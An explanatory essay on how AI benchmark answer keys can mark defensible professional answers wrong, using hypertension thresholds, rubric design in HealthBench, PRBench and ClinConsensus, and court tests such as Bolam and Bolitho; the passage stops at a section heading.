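# When an AI's answer differs from the answer key: telling a defensible professional choice from a mistake

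## What an answer key does, and five reasons an answer can fail to match it

Researchers and developers find out what an AI system can do largely by asking it questions and marking its answers against an answer key, the fixed standard an answer has to meet. A benchmark is a set of questions with a key and a scoring rule. In medicine, law, engineering and similar fields, professionals write the key, or the benchmark's makers take it from an exam for human candidates. A key works well when a question has one right answer. But professional questions often have more than one, because qualified people can draw different but sound conclusions from the same facts. An AI that reaches a sound conclusion other than the one in the key loses the mark.

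Suppose a patient's blood pressure averages 135/85, meaning 135 millimetres of mercury when the heart contracts (systolic) and 85 between beats (diastolic). In the United States, the *Guideline for the Prevention, Detection, Evaluation and Management of High Blood Pressure* (Jones, Ferdinand and colleagues, 2025) classes a systolic pressure of 130 to 139 or a diastolic pressure of 80 to 89 as stage 1 hypertension. The European Society of Cardiology (ESC, 2024) sets the threshold for hypertension at 140/90 and calls the range below it, from 120 systolic or 70 diastolic, "elevated". An AI that answers "stage 1 hypertension" therefore matches the key if a cardiologist wrote it using the American guideline but scores zero if the key follows the European one, and the reverse is true for "elevated, not hypertensive".

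Neither cardiologist has made a mistake. van den Born, Bejan-Angoulvant and colleagues (2025), in *Targets for treatment and optimal strategies for managing hypertension in 2025*, trace the American threshold to observational studies that found more heart disease and stroke among people between 130/80 and 140/90. The European committees accept that risk rises in that range but keep the threshold at 140/90 because, according to *European Hypertension Guidelines*, that is the level above which there is robust evidence that treatment helps. Virdis (2025), in *Hypertension International Guidelines*, describes this as "Same Evidence, Different Recommendations". Risk roughly doubles with every 20 points of systolic pressure, with no sudden jump at 130 or 140, so physiology doesn't settle where the threshold should be. Jones and colleagues call their choice of categories "pragmatic".

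Many people, like the patient at 135/85, fall between the two thresholds. *Trends in the hypertension care cascade under dual guideline criteria in Peru* reports that in 2024, 22.2% of the country's population had hypertension by the 140/90 threshold and 42.9% by the American one.

### The forms a key takes, and who applies it

The simplest key is a keyed option, which is just the letter of one choice. A question might offer "normal", "elevated", "stage 1 hypertension" and "stage 2 hypertension". Both defensible answers are listed, but one of them is there as a distractor, an option meant to catch people who do not know the subject.

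A reference answer is one written solution that graders compare other answers with. A rubric breaks the task into criteria, usually with points. Suppose a rubric gives three points for identifying stage 1 hypertension and two for asking for home readings. A good answer based on European guidelines would earn only two of the five points, and the low score could be mistaken for a sign of poor medical judgment. For programming tasks, the key is often a set of software tests, small programs that run the submitted code and check its output. An AI can write a function for classifying blood pressure in any way it likes, but if the correct output for 135 and 85 is set as "stage 1" in a test, a function that follows the European table fails.

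Code can mechanically check an answer against a keyed option or a set of tests. Longer reference answers and most rubrics need a reader, who may be a human professional or an LLM judge (a large language model that does the grading). Either can in principle recognize that an unexpected answer is sound, but may also fail to.

For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Most benchmarks in this sample relied at least partly on marking that leaves no discretion. Exact matching, which requires an answer to be identical to the key, was used in 81.3% of them and was the only scoring method in 40.7%. LLM judges were used in 17.1% and human ratings in 13.0%. The benchmarks date from 2024 or earlier, so LLM judges have probably become more common since. The percentages may be less precise than the decimals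 suggest, because pairs of reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately.

### Five reasons for a mismatch

When an answer and a key differ, the score sheet shows the same zero whatever the cause. There are five possible causes, and the blood pressure question can illustrate all of them:

1. The answer is wrong. An AI calls 135/85 "stage 2 hypertension", which in the American table begins at 140/90.
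2. The key is wrong. The American definition of stage 1 needs a systolic pressure of 130 to 139 *or* a diastolic pressure of 80 to 89; a key-writer who reads "or" as "and" keys a patient at 135/75 as merely elevated, and an AI that correctly answers "stage 1" loses the mark.
3. The key is outdated. An American examiner in 2016 rightly keyed 135/85 as not hypertensive, but the 2017 US guideline lowered the threshold from 140/90 to 130/80, as NEJM Clinician recounts, and nobody updated the key.
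4. The answer is the same in other words. The key reads "elevated" and the AI writes "high-normal", the European Society of Hypertension's term for a patient at 135/85.
5. Both answers are defensible. The key reads "stage 1 hypertension" and the AI gives the European classification.

A key error occurs when the answer key is wrong, outdated or incomplete. Benchmark auditors have measured how often this happens. A defensible alternative is an answer that differs from the key but that competent members of the profession could support with sound reasons. Courts have their own tests for whether a professional choice is defensible.

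The causes can be hard to tell apart. "High-normal" and "elevated" both describe the patient at 135/85, but at 125/75 the cardiologists' table still gives "elevated" while the hypertension society's gives "normal", so a grader who treats the two terms as synonyms will sometimes be wrong. In the American table, "elevated" means 120 to 129 systolic with a diastolic pressure below 80, so an AI that answers "elevated" for 135/85 may have applied the European table correctly or misremembered the American one. The grader would have to ask for the AI's reasons to tell which.

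Whether a key is outdated can depend on which body's rules apply. The International Society of Hypertension issued new global guidelines on 26 October 2026 (*ISH Hypertension news*, 2026). The Chinese journalists 朱 and 林 (2026) report in *高血压的标准改了？* ("Has the standard for hypertension changed?") that the society now calls "elevated" what it used to call "high-normal", and that the category now begins at a diastolic pressure of 80 instead of 85. A key that follows the society's 2020 edition and classifies a patient at 118/82 as "normal" therefore went out of date that week. But the hospitals the journalists asked said that the standard for diagnosing hypertension in China had not changed.

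Counting guidelines does not settle the fifth kind of mismatch either. *Variation in hypertension clinical practice guidelines* found that 44 of the 46 guidelines with a numerical threshold set it at 140/90. The 2017 American guideline was one of the two exceptions, but it would be odd to conclude that American doctors who followed it were making a mistake. It would help to make the question more specific. Adding "under the 2025 US guideline" to a question about 135/85 gives it one right answer and makes an answer based on European guidelines an error. Many disputes over keys probably start when a question writer leaves out the frame of reference because everyone nearby shares it.

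### Strict and lenient errors

A grader can make a strict error, which is marking a sound answer wrong, or a lenient error, which is marking an unsound answer right.

| | Grader marks it right | Grader marks it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer is sound** | Correct mark | Strict error |
| **Answer is unsound** | Lenient error | Correct mark |

"Sound" here includes defensible alternatives. A grader who follows the key to the letter is therefore right to mark the answer down when it is wrong, but commits a strict error in the other four kinds of mismatch. However, a grader who accepts anything that seems professional will also pass the AI that misremembered the American table.

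Strict errors are easier to find than lenient errors that come from a faulty key, because someone can reread the answers that scored zero and ask whether they deserved it. If the key-writer confused "or" with "and" and the AI makes the same mistake, the AI gets full marks and no one has a reason to check the answer. An audit that checks only mismatches will therefore tend to conclude that the scores are too low, even when they aren't.

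### Why agreement with a key is only evidence of competence

People who read a benchmark score usually care about the ability it represents, not the benchmark itself. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) gives the example of whether a system can do mathematics well enough to file taxes or price insurance. Construct validity, a term from psychological testing, is the degree to which a score measures the ability it is said to measure. Clinical competence, unlike length, can't be measured directly, and *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl's 1955 argument that a test of any such quality needs this kind of validation.

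*Measurement Without Validity* (2026) sets out three kinds of evidence that a test is valid. Content validity is the extent to which the test covers the whole ability, not only the part that is easy to measure. A medical benchmark that drops every case on which doctors disagree would have poor content validity. Criterion validity is the extent to which scores correlate with some outside standard, such as how well the system performs once people use it. Third, scores should correlate with those on tests of related abilities but not with those on tests of unrelated ones.

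A key from a single tradition, meaning a body of practice shared by one school, jurisdiction, institution or period, weakens all of this. Suppose two AI systems have equal clinical skill, but one was trained mostly on American textbooks and the other on European ones. On an American key, the first scores higher. That difference would matter to a hospital in Ohio, but it reflects familiarity with American practice rather than greater clinical skill.

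A mismatch with the key is stronger evidence of ignorance when the profession agrees on the answer. Suppose a question has four options, so that a candidate who knows nothing misses the keyed one 75% of the time. If the matter is settled, a competent doctor might miss it 5% of the time. A mismatch is then fifteen times as likely to come from the ignorant candidate, which is good evidence of ignorance. If competent doctors instead split evenly between the keyed option and a defensible alternative, they miss the key 50% of the time. A mismatch is then only one and a half times as likely to come from the ignorant candidate, which is almost no evidence. A match also becomes weaker evidence of competence, because it is only twice as likely to come from the competent candidate, compared with nearly four times when the matter is settled. Results against a key are therefore strong evidence over a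 large number of settled questions and weak evidence where the profession is divided, but a benchmark normally gives both kinds of question the same weight.

Bean and colleagues found that only 53.4% of the papers in their review offered any evidence of construct validity, meaning evidence that a benchmark measures what it is meant to measure. A test can be valid even if its makers never showed that it is, so *The Benchmark Trap* seems too harsh in concluding that the lack of such evidence makes many benchmarks "largely useless". Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K, a widely used set of school arithmetic problems, to be generally valid despite several omissions. For answers that involve subjective judgement, however, they advise against relying on exact matching or reducing the raters' views to a single point.

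### Why professional judgement differs from arithmetic

GSM8K can use exact matching because arithmetic answers don't vary by country and each question contains everything needed to work out the answer. Clinical questions rarely contain all the information needed. An exam might give one blood pressure reading of 135/85 and ask for a diagnosis, but Jones and colleagues hold that a single reading is inadequate for clinical decisions. They call for an average of at least two readings on each of at least two occasions, followed by confirmation outside the clinic. The best answer to the exam question may be to measure again, but that isn't among the options. Candidates who pick an option must assume the missing facts, and two careful people can make different assumptions.

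Professionals also have to weigh aims against each other. The chairs of the ESC task force said that a systolic pressure of 120 under treatment appears to reduce risk most. They set the target at 120 to 129, partly because readings in everyday practice can run 5 to 10 points higher than in trials, and partly because patients had told them they preferred lifestyle changes to medication unless their pressure was in the hypertensive range. Calculation can't settle how many unwanted prescriptions are acceptable for each stroke prevented, and another committee with the same data could reasonably choose a different target.

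An answer can also differ from the key because a profession often has several accepted methods. Take the patient at 135/85 again, with no other illness and a low risk of heart disease, whose blood pressure has not come down after six months of diet and exercise. Jones and colleagues recommend starting medication. The ESC recommends it in this range for people whose ten-year risk is at least 10% or who have certain other conditions, so this patient would not get it. Van den Born and colleagues report that the European Society of Hypertension advises doctors only to consider drugs at this level, and only for people who already have cardiovascular disease. The Americans and the Europeans also use different calculators to estimate the risk. The disagreement here affects the patient's treatment as well as the label, and a rubric line that reads "starts medication" would reward one sound plan and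 penalise another.

The disagreement has limits. All the guidelines that van den Born and colleagues compared recommend medication once a pressure of 140/90 or more is confirmed, with some latitude for the very old and for places where drugs are scarce. None of them supports advising a fifty-year-old with a confirmed 165/105 to go without treatment, so an answer key is right to mark that advice wrong.

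## How a key is written and whose practice it records

Whether 135/85 counts as hypertension in a key depends on who wrote the key and when. A benchmark's makers recruit experts, who draft tasks and criteria. Other experts review the drafts, someone settles the disagreements, and the makers freeze the result so that every AI system takes the same test. The resulting key reflects local practice, such as a country's guidelines or the treatments a clinic offers, and the question often doesn't mention it.

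OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) tests chatbots on health conversations. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) is a similar test for law and finance, and *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) is one for Chinese medicine. In all three, an LLM judge applies rubrics that professionals wrote.

| | HealthBench | PRBench | ClinConsensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher | OpenAI | Scale AI | Alibaba |
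| Experts | 262 physicians | 182 legal and finance professionals | 141 physicians |
| Tasks | 5,000 conversations | 1,100 questions | 2,500 cases |
| Criteria | 48,562 (median 11 per conversation) | 19,356 (10 to 30 per question) | 75,000 (30 per case) |
| Geography | Physicians from 60 countries | Questions about 114 countries | China |

### Recruiting the experts

HealthBench's physicians had practised in 60 countries and covered 26 specialties. But its 5,000 conversations average about 19 per physician, so any one rubric still reflects the training and workplace of one person or a few.

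PRBench spreads its experts even more thinly, with 182 people covering 114 countries and 47 US states and territories. For some countries, the key probably reflects one lawyer's view of the law. The lawyers needed a law degree, and the finance experts needed a master's degree, a professional qualification or six years of experience. The experts wrote all their questions in English, including questions about countries where clients and courts use another language.

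A key can also reflect where its writers work. One hundred doctors at tertiary hospitals, the large referral centres at the top of China's system, wrote about 1,800 of the 2,500 ClinConsensus cases. A doctor who can order a scan the same afternoon may write a criterion that requires one, which a village clinic couldn't meet.

Reviewers in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), a study of clinics in Nairobi, used a grading form which states that they are judging clinical officers, who have less training than physicians, in busy clinics with few resources. The form also states that these clinics refer patients elsewhere for HIV or tuberculosis treatment rather than starting it themselves. A hospital's key might require a plan to start tuberculosis treatment, which would be a mistake under the Nairobi form.

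### Drafting the task and the criteria

One HealthBench conversation involves a breastfeeding woman with postpartum depression who takes 50 mg of sertraline, an antidepressant. She asks when to take her dose to feel less groggy, and what else might keep her going. Language models generated most of HealthBench's conversations, as Zheng and colleagues note, but physicians wrote the grading criteria. Each criterion has a description, a label for the ability it tests, such as accuracy or completeness, and a number of points, which is positive for desirable content and negative for harmful content.

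To score an answer, the judge adds up the points for every criterion it meets, including negative points, and divides by the total positive points available. If a conversation offers 50 positive points, missing a nine-point criterion lowers the score by 18 percentage points. The weights are therefore part of the key, and they are a matter of opinion. *GAPS* (2025), which presents a competing benchmark with rubrics generated from guidelines, objects that HealthBench's weights lack a clear reason for ranking one element above another.

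PRBench mixes criteria that any banker would accept with criteria that seem to reflect local practice. One question asks how a bank can keep enough liquid assets through a market shock without having to sell assets. An answer gets ten points for defining the liquidity ratio as high-quality liquid assets divided by the cash the bank would lose over 30 days of stress. It gets another seven for saying the bank should use same-day borrowing first and longer borrowing only if needed. The definition is standard, but the order of borrowing reads like one bank's contingency plan. A treasurer whose bank has a different plan could give sound advice and lose the seven points.

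ClinConsensus is more explicit about the practice it records. It adapts a list of 73 general criteria to each case. Under one criterion, the AI should use Chinese guidelines first, then East Asian and pan-Asian ones, then those written for other populations, and give reasons for any departure from this order. Other criteria rule out drugs that China's regulator hasn't approved or require the AI to send patients to the right tier of hospital.

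Even within China, a rubric lists more than a competent doctor would say. Zheng and colleagues asked physicians at leading hospitals to answer 285 of the cases, and an independent group of physicians marked the answers, which met 10.2 of the 30 criteria on average. Much of the gap is probably because few doctors would write out 30 points for one patient. Some of it may also be because a list this long includes its author's preferences. The makers used this average as the minimum for an AI, which gets no credit on their main measure if it meets fewer than ten criteria.

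### Review, and what happens to the minority view

In PRBench, a second expert reviews and edits each draft and sends comments to the author. Once the rubrics were complete, Akyürek and colleagues asked independent experts whether each criterion was accurate, relevant and well constructed, and the experts agreed 93.9% of the time. This is good evidence against outright errors but weaker evidence that the rubric is the only reasonable one, because a lawyer can find an argument accurate and relevant and still prefer a different one.

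A physician other than the author also reviews every ClinConsensus case. In the two groups that produced most of the cases or used the same rule, the makers dropped any case that still had problems after three rounds of revision. This rule presumably removes cases on which two good doctors can't agree as well as badly written ones, so the finished benchmark may contain less disagreement than the hospitals where its makers work.

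ClinConsensus also removed cases on which three AI models together scored above 50%, to keep the test difficult. But an AI scores badly both when it doesn't know the answer and when the rubric insists on one doctor's unusual plan. The filter keeps both kinds of case, so it probably raises the share of unusual rubrics.

Most HealthBench criteria apply to a single conversation, but 34 are "consensus criteria", which the makers defined in advance and several physicians validated. These cover general behaviour such as referring emergencies, asking for missing context and expressing uncertainty. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) reports that 3,671 of the 5,000 conversations have at least one consensus criterion that earns points.

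A consensus criterion protects an AI from the quirks of a single author, but it also hides dissent. The rubric entry has fields for a description, points and a label, but none for a physician's disagreement or her reasons. Even when the wording is agreed, physicians can disagree about whether an answer meets it. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) found that physicians who graded answers against the consensus criteria split in 22.5% of cases.

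In the criteria for single conversations, some of the dissent is still visible. Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026), in *JHealthBench-L*, adapted 79 HealthBench conversations for use in Japan and had physicians check every criterion. They found that the rubric for the woman on sertraline merged the lists of several physicians without reconciling them:

- An answer gains seven points for suggesting that she might split or skip a dose if fatigue builds up.
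- It loses ten points for recommending such a change without telling her to consult her psychiatrist first.
- It loses eight points for suggesting that changes to the schedule always require seeing a healthcare provider first.

An AI that recommends splitting the dose can therefore gain seven points and lose ten for the same sentence. If it adds that she must always see her doctor first, it may lose eight instead.

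One Japanese reviewer argued that patients who stop an antidepressant on their own risk withdrawal and relapse, and the final review changed the seven-point reward to a ten-point penalty. The new rule may well be safer. But the key no longer shows that a physician thought a split dose was reasonable, so someone who reads only the new version would not know that the experts had disagreed.

The same rubric penalised advice to increase caffeine while breastfeeding and rewarded advice to use caffeine against drowsiness. The reviewers kept both views by adding a limit of about 200 to 300 mg a day, or two to three cups of coffee, an amount that has little effect on breast milk. Asking each expert when their advice applies can preserve information that would be lost in a vote.

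Zheng and colleagues estimate that writing one case took a physician 8 to 16 hours, and review took another 2 to 4. Hisada and colleagues decided against having several physicians write each Japanese rubric independently, partly because of the cost and partly because pooled lists can contradict each other. Instead, one specialist wrote the rubric for each case, starting from a language model's draft, and two other physicians reviewed it.

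### Taking a frozen key abroad

Freezing a key makes scores comparable, but people who use the key elsewhere also adopt its assumptions. Hisada, Endo and colleagues (2025), in *Filling the clinical gaps in the benchmark*, translated HealthBench's conversations into Japanese and asked a language model whether the conversations and rubrics suited Japan. The model judged 82.1% of the conversations usable as they were, but only 39.1% of the rubrics. This suggests that expected answers vary between countries more than patients' questions do.

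The 39.1% figure probably overstates the problem. No physician checked the labels, and the model appears to have given each conversation's whole rubric a single label, so one foreign phone number could have been enough to fail the entire rubric. The later Japanese study counted individual criteria and classed 335 of 1,022, or about a third, as adaptations to Japanese practice. One of these replaced American blood pressure stages with those of the Japanese Society of Hypertension. Even a third may be too high for HealthBench as a whole, because the researchers deliberately drew most of their sample from conversations that seemed to need changes.

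In an example from the 2025 study, GPT-4.1 advised a patient newly diagnosed with diabetes to eat fish, tofu and natto, a Japanese dish of fermented soybeans. The answer failed a criterion that asked for more protein to keep the patient full, with examples such as cottage cheese and Greek yogurt. The answer didn't mention feeling full, which is a fair reason to mark it down, but the judge also penalized it for leaving out yogurt.

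The effect was larger in a conversation about chest pain. The original was in Brazilian Portuguese, and its rubric gave nine points for telling the user to call one of Brazil's emergency numbers, advice that was correct for Brazil. In the Japanese translation, none of the 54 answers from 18 AI models met this criterion. When the researchers changed the number to Japan's 119, 48 of the same 54 met it. The score of one answer, which told the user to call 119 and not to drive, rose from 0.51 to 0.84 once the whole rubric was adapted to Japan.

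Hisada and colleagues also marked identical answers with the translated and the adapted rubrics. The verdict changed on 17.7% of the criteria they had reworded, and on 25.5% of those they had adapted specifically to Japan. Some of these changes came from inconsistent judging, since the verdict also changed on 7.3% of the criteria that were the same in both versions. Some of the rest came from correcting old mistakes in HealthBench.

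However, the average score across the 18 models rose by only 0.027, and their ranking stayed much the same. The translated key is therefore good enough for finding the best model, but not for judging whether a model gives good advice to patients in Japan, because errors in individual criteria partly cancel out in the average.

### Would guidelines fix it?

Mutisya, Gitau and colleagues (2025) make a broader criticism from Kenya in *Rethinking Evidence Hierarchies in Medical Language Benchmarks*. They argue that HealthBench's reliance on expert opinion risks turning regional habits and individual doctors' quirks into a standard. They also point to its thin coverage of neglected tropical diseases and to mismatches with local guidelines. They propose linking each criterion to a specific version of a clinical guideline, giving more weight to stronger evidence, and letting local circumstances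 override the general rule. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that Mutisya and colleagues ran no evaluation, so their critique doesn't show how many criteria would change.

One later count suggests that expert opinion and guidelines mostly agree. *Position* (2026) checked the criteria of HealthBench Professional, a related benchmark that uses real conversations with clinicians. Of 985 clinical criteria, 881 (89%) had support in a guideline and 28 contradicted one. For another 67, the guideline had nothing relevant. The other nine gave firm answers to questions on which, according to the guideline, experts disagreed or evidence was lacking. A language model did most of the checking, but the researchers inspected its work and estimated an error rate of at most 3%.

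Even when a guideline supports an answer, we need to know whose guideline it is, as the patient at 135/85 shows. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026), which marks AI treatment plans against the reference work *BMJ Best Practice*, acknowledges that this is a single editorial source. It may differ from national guidelines, and it doesn't cover all the changes poorer countries need for their different drugs, tests and common diseases.

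A guideline is still an improvement on an unnamed doctor's opinion, because anyone can look it up and see when it changes. In *Retrieval-Augmented Clinical Benchmarking for Contextual Model Testing in Kenyan Primary Care*, Mutisya and colleagues (2025) draw their questions from Kenya's national guidelines. Their key is as tied to one tradition as an American key, but they identify that tradition, and it is the one followed in the clinics where people would use the AI.

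### Schools within one country

National guidelines don't settle every question either. Akyürek and colleagues give "Should we elect LIFO or FIFO for tax reporting?" as an example of a finance question. LIFO and FIFO are two ways to work out the cost of the goods a company has sold. Under FIFO ("first in, first out"), the company counts its oldest stock as sold first, and under LIFO ("last in, first out"), it counts its newest. Suppose a shop buys 100 lamps at $10 each and later another 100 at $12, then sells 100 at $15. Its gross profit is $500 under FIFO and $300 under LIFO.

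American rules allow both FIFO and LIFO, while international standards (IFRS) forbid LIFO. If a question about an American shop gives only the purchases and sales, the figure from either method is defensible, but an accountant who has always worked with FIFO may enter the FIFO figure, $500, in the answer key without noticing that she has made a choice.

Medicine has similar divisions. Japanese doctors also prescribe Kampo, a traditional herbal medicine, and Hisada and colleagues mention a separate benchmark for it, KampoBench. An answer that scores well on KampoBench might score poorly on a rubric for general medicine, even though Japanese physicians reviewed both.

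### When a key should take sides

A good key does not have to accept every tradition. The Nairobi clinics need an AI that refers patients with suspected tuberculosis, because that is how their patients get treatment. If the key accepted any plan a competent doctor somewhere might support, an AI that tried to start the drugs on the spot would pass. The local key is therefore better for testing whether an AI can work in those clinics.

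But the AI has to know which rules apply. Akyürek and colleagues encouraged their experts to hint at the jurisdiction in their questions, which they say "helps reduce subjectivity in rubric creation". It also helps them distinguish an AI that ignored the location it was given from one that had to guess. Applying Texas law to a question about California is a mistake if the question mentions California. If the question names no state, a lawyer would probably ask which one applies, and an AI that does the same deserves credit.

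Language is a weaker hint about whose practice a key records. A question in Chinese probably comes from China, but it could come from Singapore, where other guidelines and drug approvals apply. Zheng and colleagues accept that their benchmark would need new validation before use in another health system.

Naming the country may not be enough, because rules also change over time. The Japanese adaptation uses hypertension guidelines from 2025 and a vaccination policy for the 2026 financial year, so a question that relies on either should give the date. Employers make other choices, such as how to value inventory. If the AI knows only that the lamp shop is in the United States, it can defend two profit figures, but $500 is the only defensible one once the question says that the shop uses FIFO.

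## What makes a departure from the standard answer defensible

Both profit figures for the lamp shop are easy to defend because American accounting rules expressly allow both methods. Professions rarely publish a list of permitted answers, so someone usually has to decide whether an unlisted one is sound. Courts have done this for decades, in patients' lawsuits against doctors and in candidates' challenges to exam results. The courts' tests differ enough that the same answer can pass one and fail another.

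Suppose an exam question describes the low-risk patient, a man whose blood pressure is still 135/85 after six months of diet and exercise. The question asks for the next step and names no country. The key follows the American guideline and reads "start medication". An AI answers, as the European cardiologists would, that he should not start medication yet, because at his level of risk a drug would prevent very little and could have side effects. It recommends that he keep up the diet and exercise and have his blood pressure checked again in a year.

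### A responsible body of professionals

In August 1954, John Bolam received electroconvulsive therapy for depression, in which a current through the brain causes a convulsion. The hospital gave him no relaxant drug and did little to hold him down, and the convulsion dislocated both his hips and fractured his pelvis. He sued, and in *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (Queen's Bench Division, 1957), the expert witnesses disagreed about technique. Some doctors used relaxant drugs, some used restraining sheets and some held the patient by hand.

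The judge, McNair, told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if he follows "a practice accepted as proper by a responsible body of medical men". There could be more than one proper standard, and the jury did not have to decide which was better. The jury found for the hospital.

McNair also said that a doctor's personal belief in a technique is no defence unless he has reasonable grounds for it, and that he can't persist with an old technique once substantially all informed opinion has turned against it. The jury had to judge the treatment by what doctors knew in 1954, not what they had learned by the time of the trial in 1957.

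Dr Randall, a psychiatrist who gave evidence for Bolam at the trial, said that he always warned patients about the treatment. When McNair asked whether other competent people might take the contrary view, Randall agreed that they might. An expert who would have answered differently can therefore still judge well whether an answer is defensible, provided graders ask what competent colleagues might do as well as what the expert prefers.

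The AI's answer passes this test because the European committee is a responsible body, even if most American cardiologists would prescribe a drug. In *Maynard v West Midlands Regional Health Authority*, Lord Scarman held that a patient cannot prove negligence just by showing that a competent body of opinion thinks a decision wrong, if an equally competent body supports it. Nor can the patient prove it just by showing that an operation turned out to be unnecessary. By the same reasoning, even if our patient had a stroke two years later, the advice would have been defensible when the AI gave it.

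### When the supporters' reasons do not stand up

A test that requires only that a choice have supporters can fail, because a whole group of professionals can share a bad habit. The House of Lords, then the highest British court, addressed this problem in *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997). *The Bolam Test Lives On* (1998), a comment in the *Singapore Journal of Legal Studies*, recounts the case.

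Patrick Bolitho, aged two, was in hospital with breathing difficulties. Nurses called the senior doctor during two bad episodes, but neither she nor a deputy came. After a third episode his heart stopped, and he suffered severe brain damage and later died. The health authority admitted that a doctor should have come. But only intubation (putting a tube into his airway) would have saved him, and the doctor said she would not have intubated even if she had come. The case therefore depended on whether a competent doctor could have made that choice.

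Five experts said that any competent doctor would have intubated after the second episode. Three said that intubation would have been inappropriate, because the child's breathing did not seem to be steadily failing between the episodes. The trial judge doubted the logic of leaving him without a tube, but felt he could not substitute his own view for the medical experts'. The family lost, and the House of Lords upheld the decision. Intubating a small child meant anaesthetic, ventilation and considerable distress, so an expert could reasonably weigh those risks against the danger of not intubating.

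However, the Lords added that a judge can reject expert opinion that "cannot be logically supported at all", though this will seldom happen. Their medical example was *Hucks v Cole* (1968). A doctor knew that a patient's skin infection could lead to blood poisoning but did not give her penicillin. Several distinguished doctors testified that they would have done the same. The court still found him negligent, because he had knowingly taken a grave risk that was cheap and easy to avoid, and the doctors who supported him had no good reason for taking it.

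*The Bolam Test Lives On* objects that the judge in *Bolitho* should have had more freedom to prefer the five experts to the three. He would have been choosing between witnesses, as judges do in every other kind of case, rather than overruling medicine with a layman's opinion. The objection seems even stronger when a cardiologist is marking an exam, because a cardiologist doesn't need to defer to other cardiologists as a judge does.

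The AI's answer also passes the *Bolitho* test, because it weighs a small benefit against possible harm. If the AI had instead made the same recommendation by claiming that blood pressure drugs do not work below 140/90, its reason would have been bad, since the European guideline recommends drugs in this range for people at higher risk. In court this might not matter, because expert witnesses can supply better reasons than the doctor had at the time, but a grader measuring the AI's ability should not supply reasons on the AI's behalf.

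### Which options an answer can leave out

Rubrics often give points for mentioning alternatives, so graders also need to know which ones a competent answer must include. The UK Supreme Court addressed this question in *McCulloch and others v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023).

Neil McCulloch died at 39 after fluid around his heart stopped it from filling. His family argued that his cardiologist should have told him about anti-inflammatory drugs such as ibuprofen. One expert said it was usual to prescribe them even to a patient without pain, because they would reduce the fluid. Another saw no benefit unless the patient was in pain, and pointed to McCulloch's stomach problems. The trial judge found neither view unreasonable or illogical, and the family lost in every court.

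The Supreme Court explained the rule with a hypothetical case. Ten treatments are possible, and each has the support of some responsible body of doctors. The patient's doctor decides that only four are reasonable for this patient, and a responsible body of doctors agrees with her. She must then tell the patient about all four, not just the one she prefers, and about having no treatment if that is also reasonable. She need not mention the other six.

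Suppose the rubric for our question includes the line "mentions medication as an option". If the AI considers medication inappropriate at this level of risk, *McCulloch* supports leaving it out. If the AI thinks medication is reasonable but slightly worse, it should have said so. The grader can't tell from the omission alone which view the AI held, so the fair approach is to ask the AI or look at the reasons it gave.

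Professional agreement does not excuse every omission. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), a doctor did not tell a pregnant woman with diabetes that she had a 9–10% risk of the baby's shoulders becoming stuck, because the doctor thought she would ask for a caesarean if she knew. The court held that a doctor must disclose a risk if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to attach significance to it, even if other doctors would also have kept quiet. The patient decides which risks to run, so an AI that advises against medication should tell the man that his risk of heart disease is somewhat higher than it would be at a lower blood pressure. A rubric can fairly penalize an answer that leaves this out.

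### How many supporters are enough

The English cases don't set a minimum size for a responsible body. American courts have argued about this at length under the "two schools of thought" doctrine, which protects a doctor who chose one of two accepted treatments. Arizona and Florida require only a "respectable minority". Pennsylvania's courts switched between requiring "reputable and respected" supporters and requiring a "considerable number" of them until the state's Supreme Court settled the question in *Jones v. Chidester* (1992).

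Billy Jones suffered nerve damage after a surgeon used a tourniquet on his leg. Experts for each side supported its case, and the trial judge told the jury that a "reputable and respected" body of support was enough to defend the surgeon's choice. The higher court ordered a new trial, holding that a doctor needs the support of "a considerable number of recognized and respected professionals" in the field. This can be less than a majority, but a "small minority" is not enough. The court refused to give an exact number.

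Suppose 30 of a country's 1,000 cardiologists favour an unusual treatment, and all 30 are well regarded. *Bolam* may well protect a doctor who uses it, but *Jones* probably doesn't. The AI's answer avoids this difficulty because a whole European society supports it. It might not have avoided it under the 1935 version of the Pennsylvania rule, which required the supporters to be in good standing in the doctor's own "community". The 1992 wording refers instead to the doctor's area of expertise, which seems to let specialists elsewhere count.

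The judges also disagreed about who decides whether a second school exists. The majority left it to the jury once an expert had given factual reasons for thinking that there were enough supporters, while Justice Zappala wanted the trial judge to decide. In *Gala v. Hamilton* (1998, reproduced on FindLaw), the court held that expert testimony was enough, even if the supporters had published nothing. This is sensible in a trial, where the other side can cross-examine the expert. Nobody cross-examines a benchmark's reviewers, so a published source is safer than one reviewer's assurance that many colleagues would agree.

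### A margin for numbers

English courts allow a percentage margin when a professional's answer is a number. In *Singer & Friedlander v John D Wood* (1977), a land valuation case, the judge accepted that competent valuers can differ by about 10% either side of the right figure, or 15% in exceptional cases. *K/S Lincoln v CB Richard Ellis Hotels* (2010) refined this to 5% for a standard home, 10% for a one-off property and 15% or more for one with exceptional features.

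The court hears expert valuers, decides on its own best figure and then applies the margin of error to it. If it puts a building at £1,000,000 and allows 10%, any valuation from £900,000 to £1,100,000 is acceptable. A client who sues must normally show that the valuation was outside this range. If it was inside, the valuer generally escapes liability even if the working contains mistakes. Under *Bolitho*, by contrast, a court could in principle condemn an otherwise well-supported choice because of the reasons behind it.

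Many benchmark questions in finance and engineering have numerical answers, and for these it is simple and fair to accept any answer within a set percentage of the key. But the right percentage depends on the field. A margin of ten percent is reasonable for valuing an unusual hotel, but around a systolic pressure of 140 it runs from 126 to 154, which covers parts of three categories in the American table and would allow both answers in the disagreement about hypertension. The same margin can also be too narrow. If the key gives the patient's ten-year risk as 4% and the AI, using a European calculator, gets 5%, the AI's figure is a quarter higher, but the difference would not change his treatment under any guideline.

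### Latitude for the exam candidate

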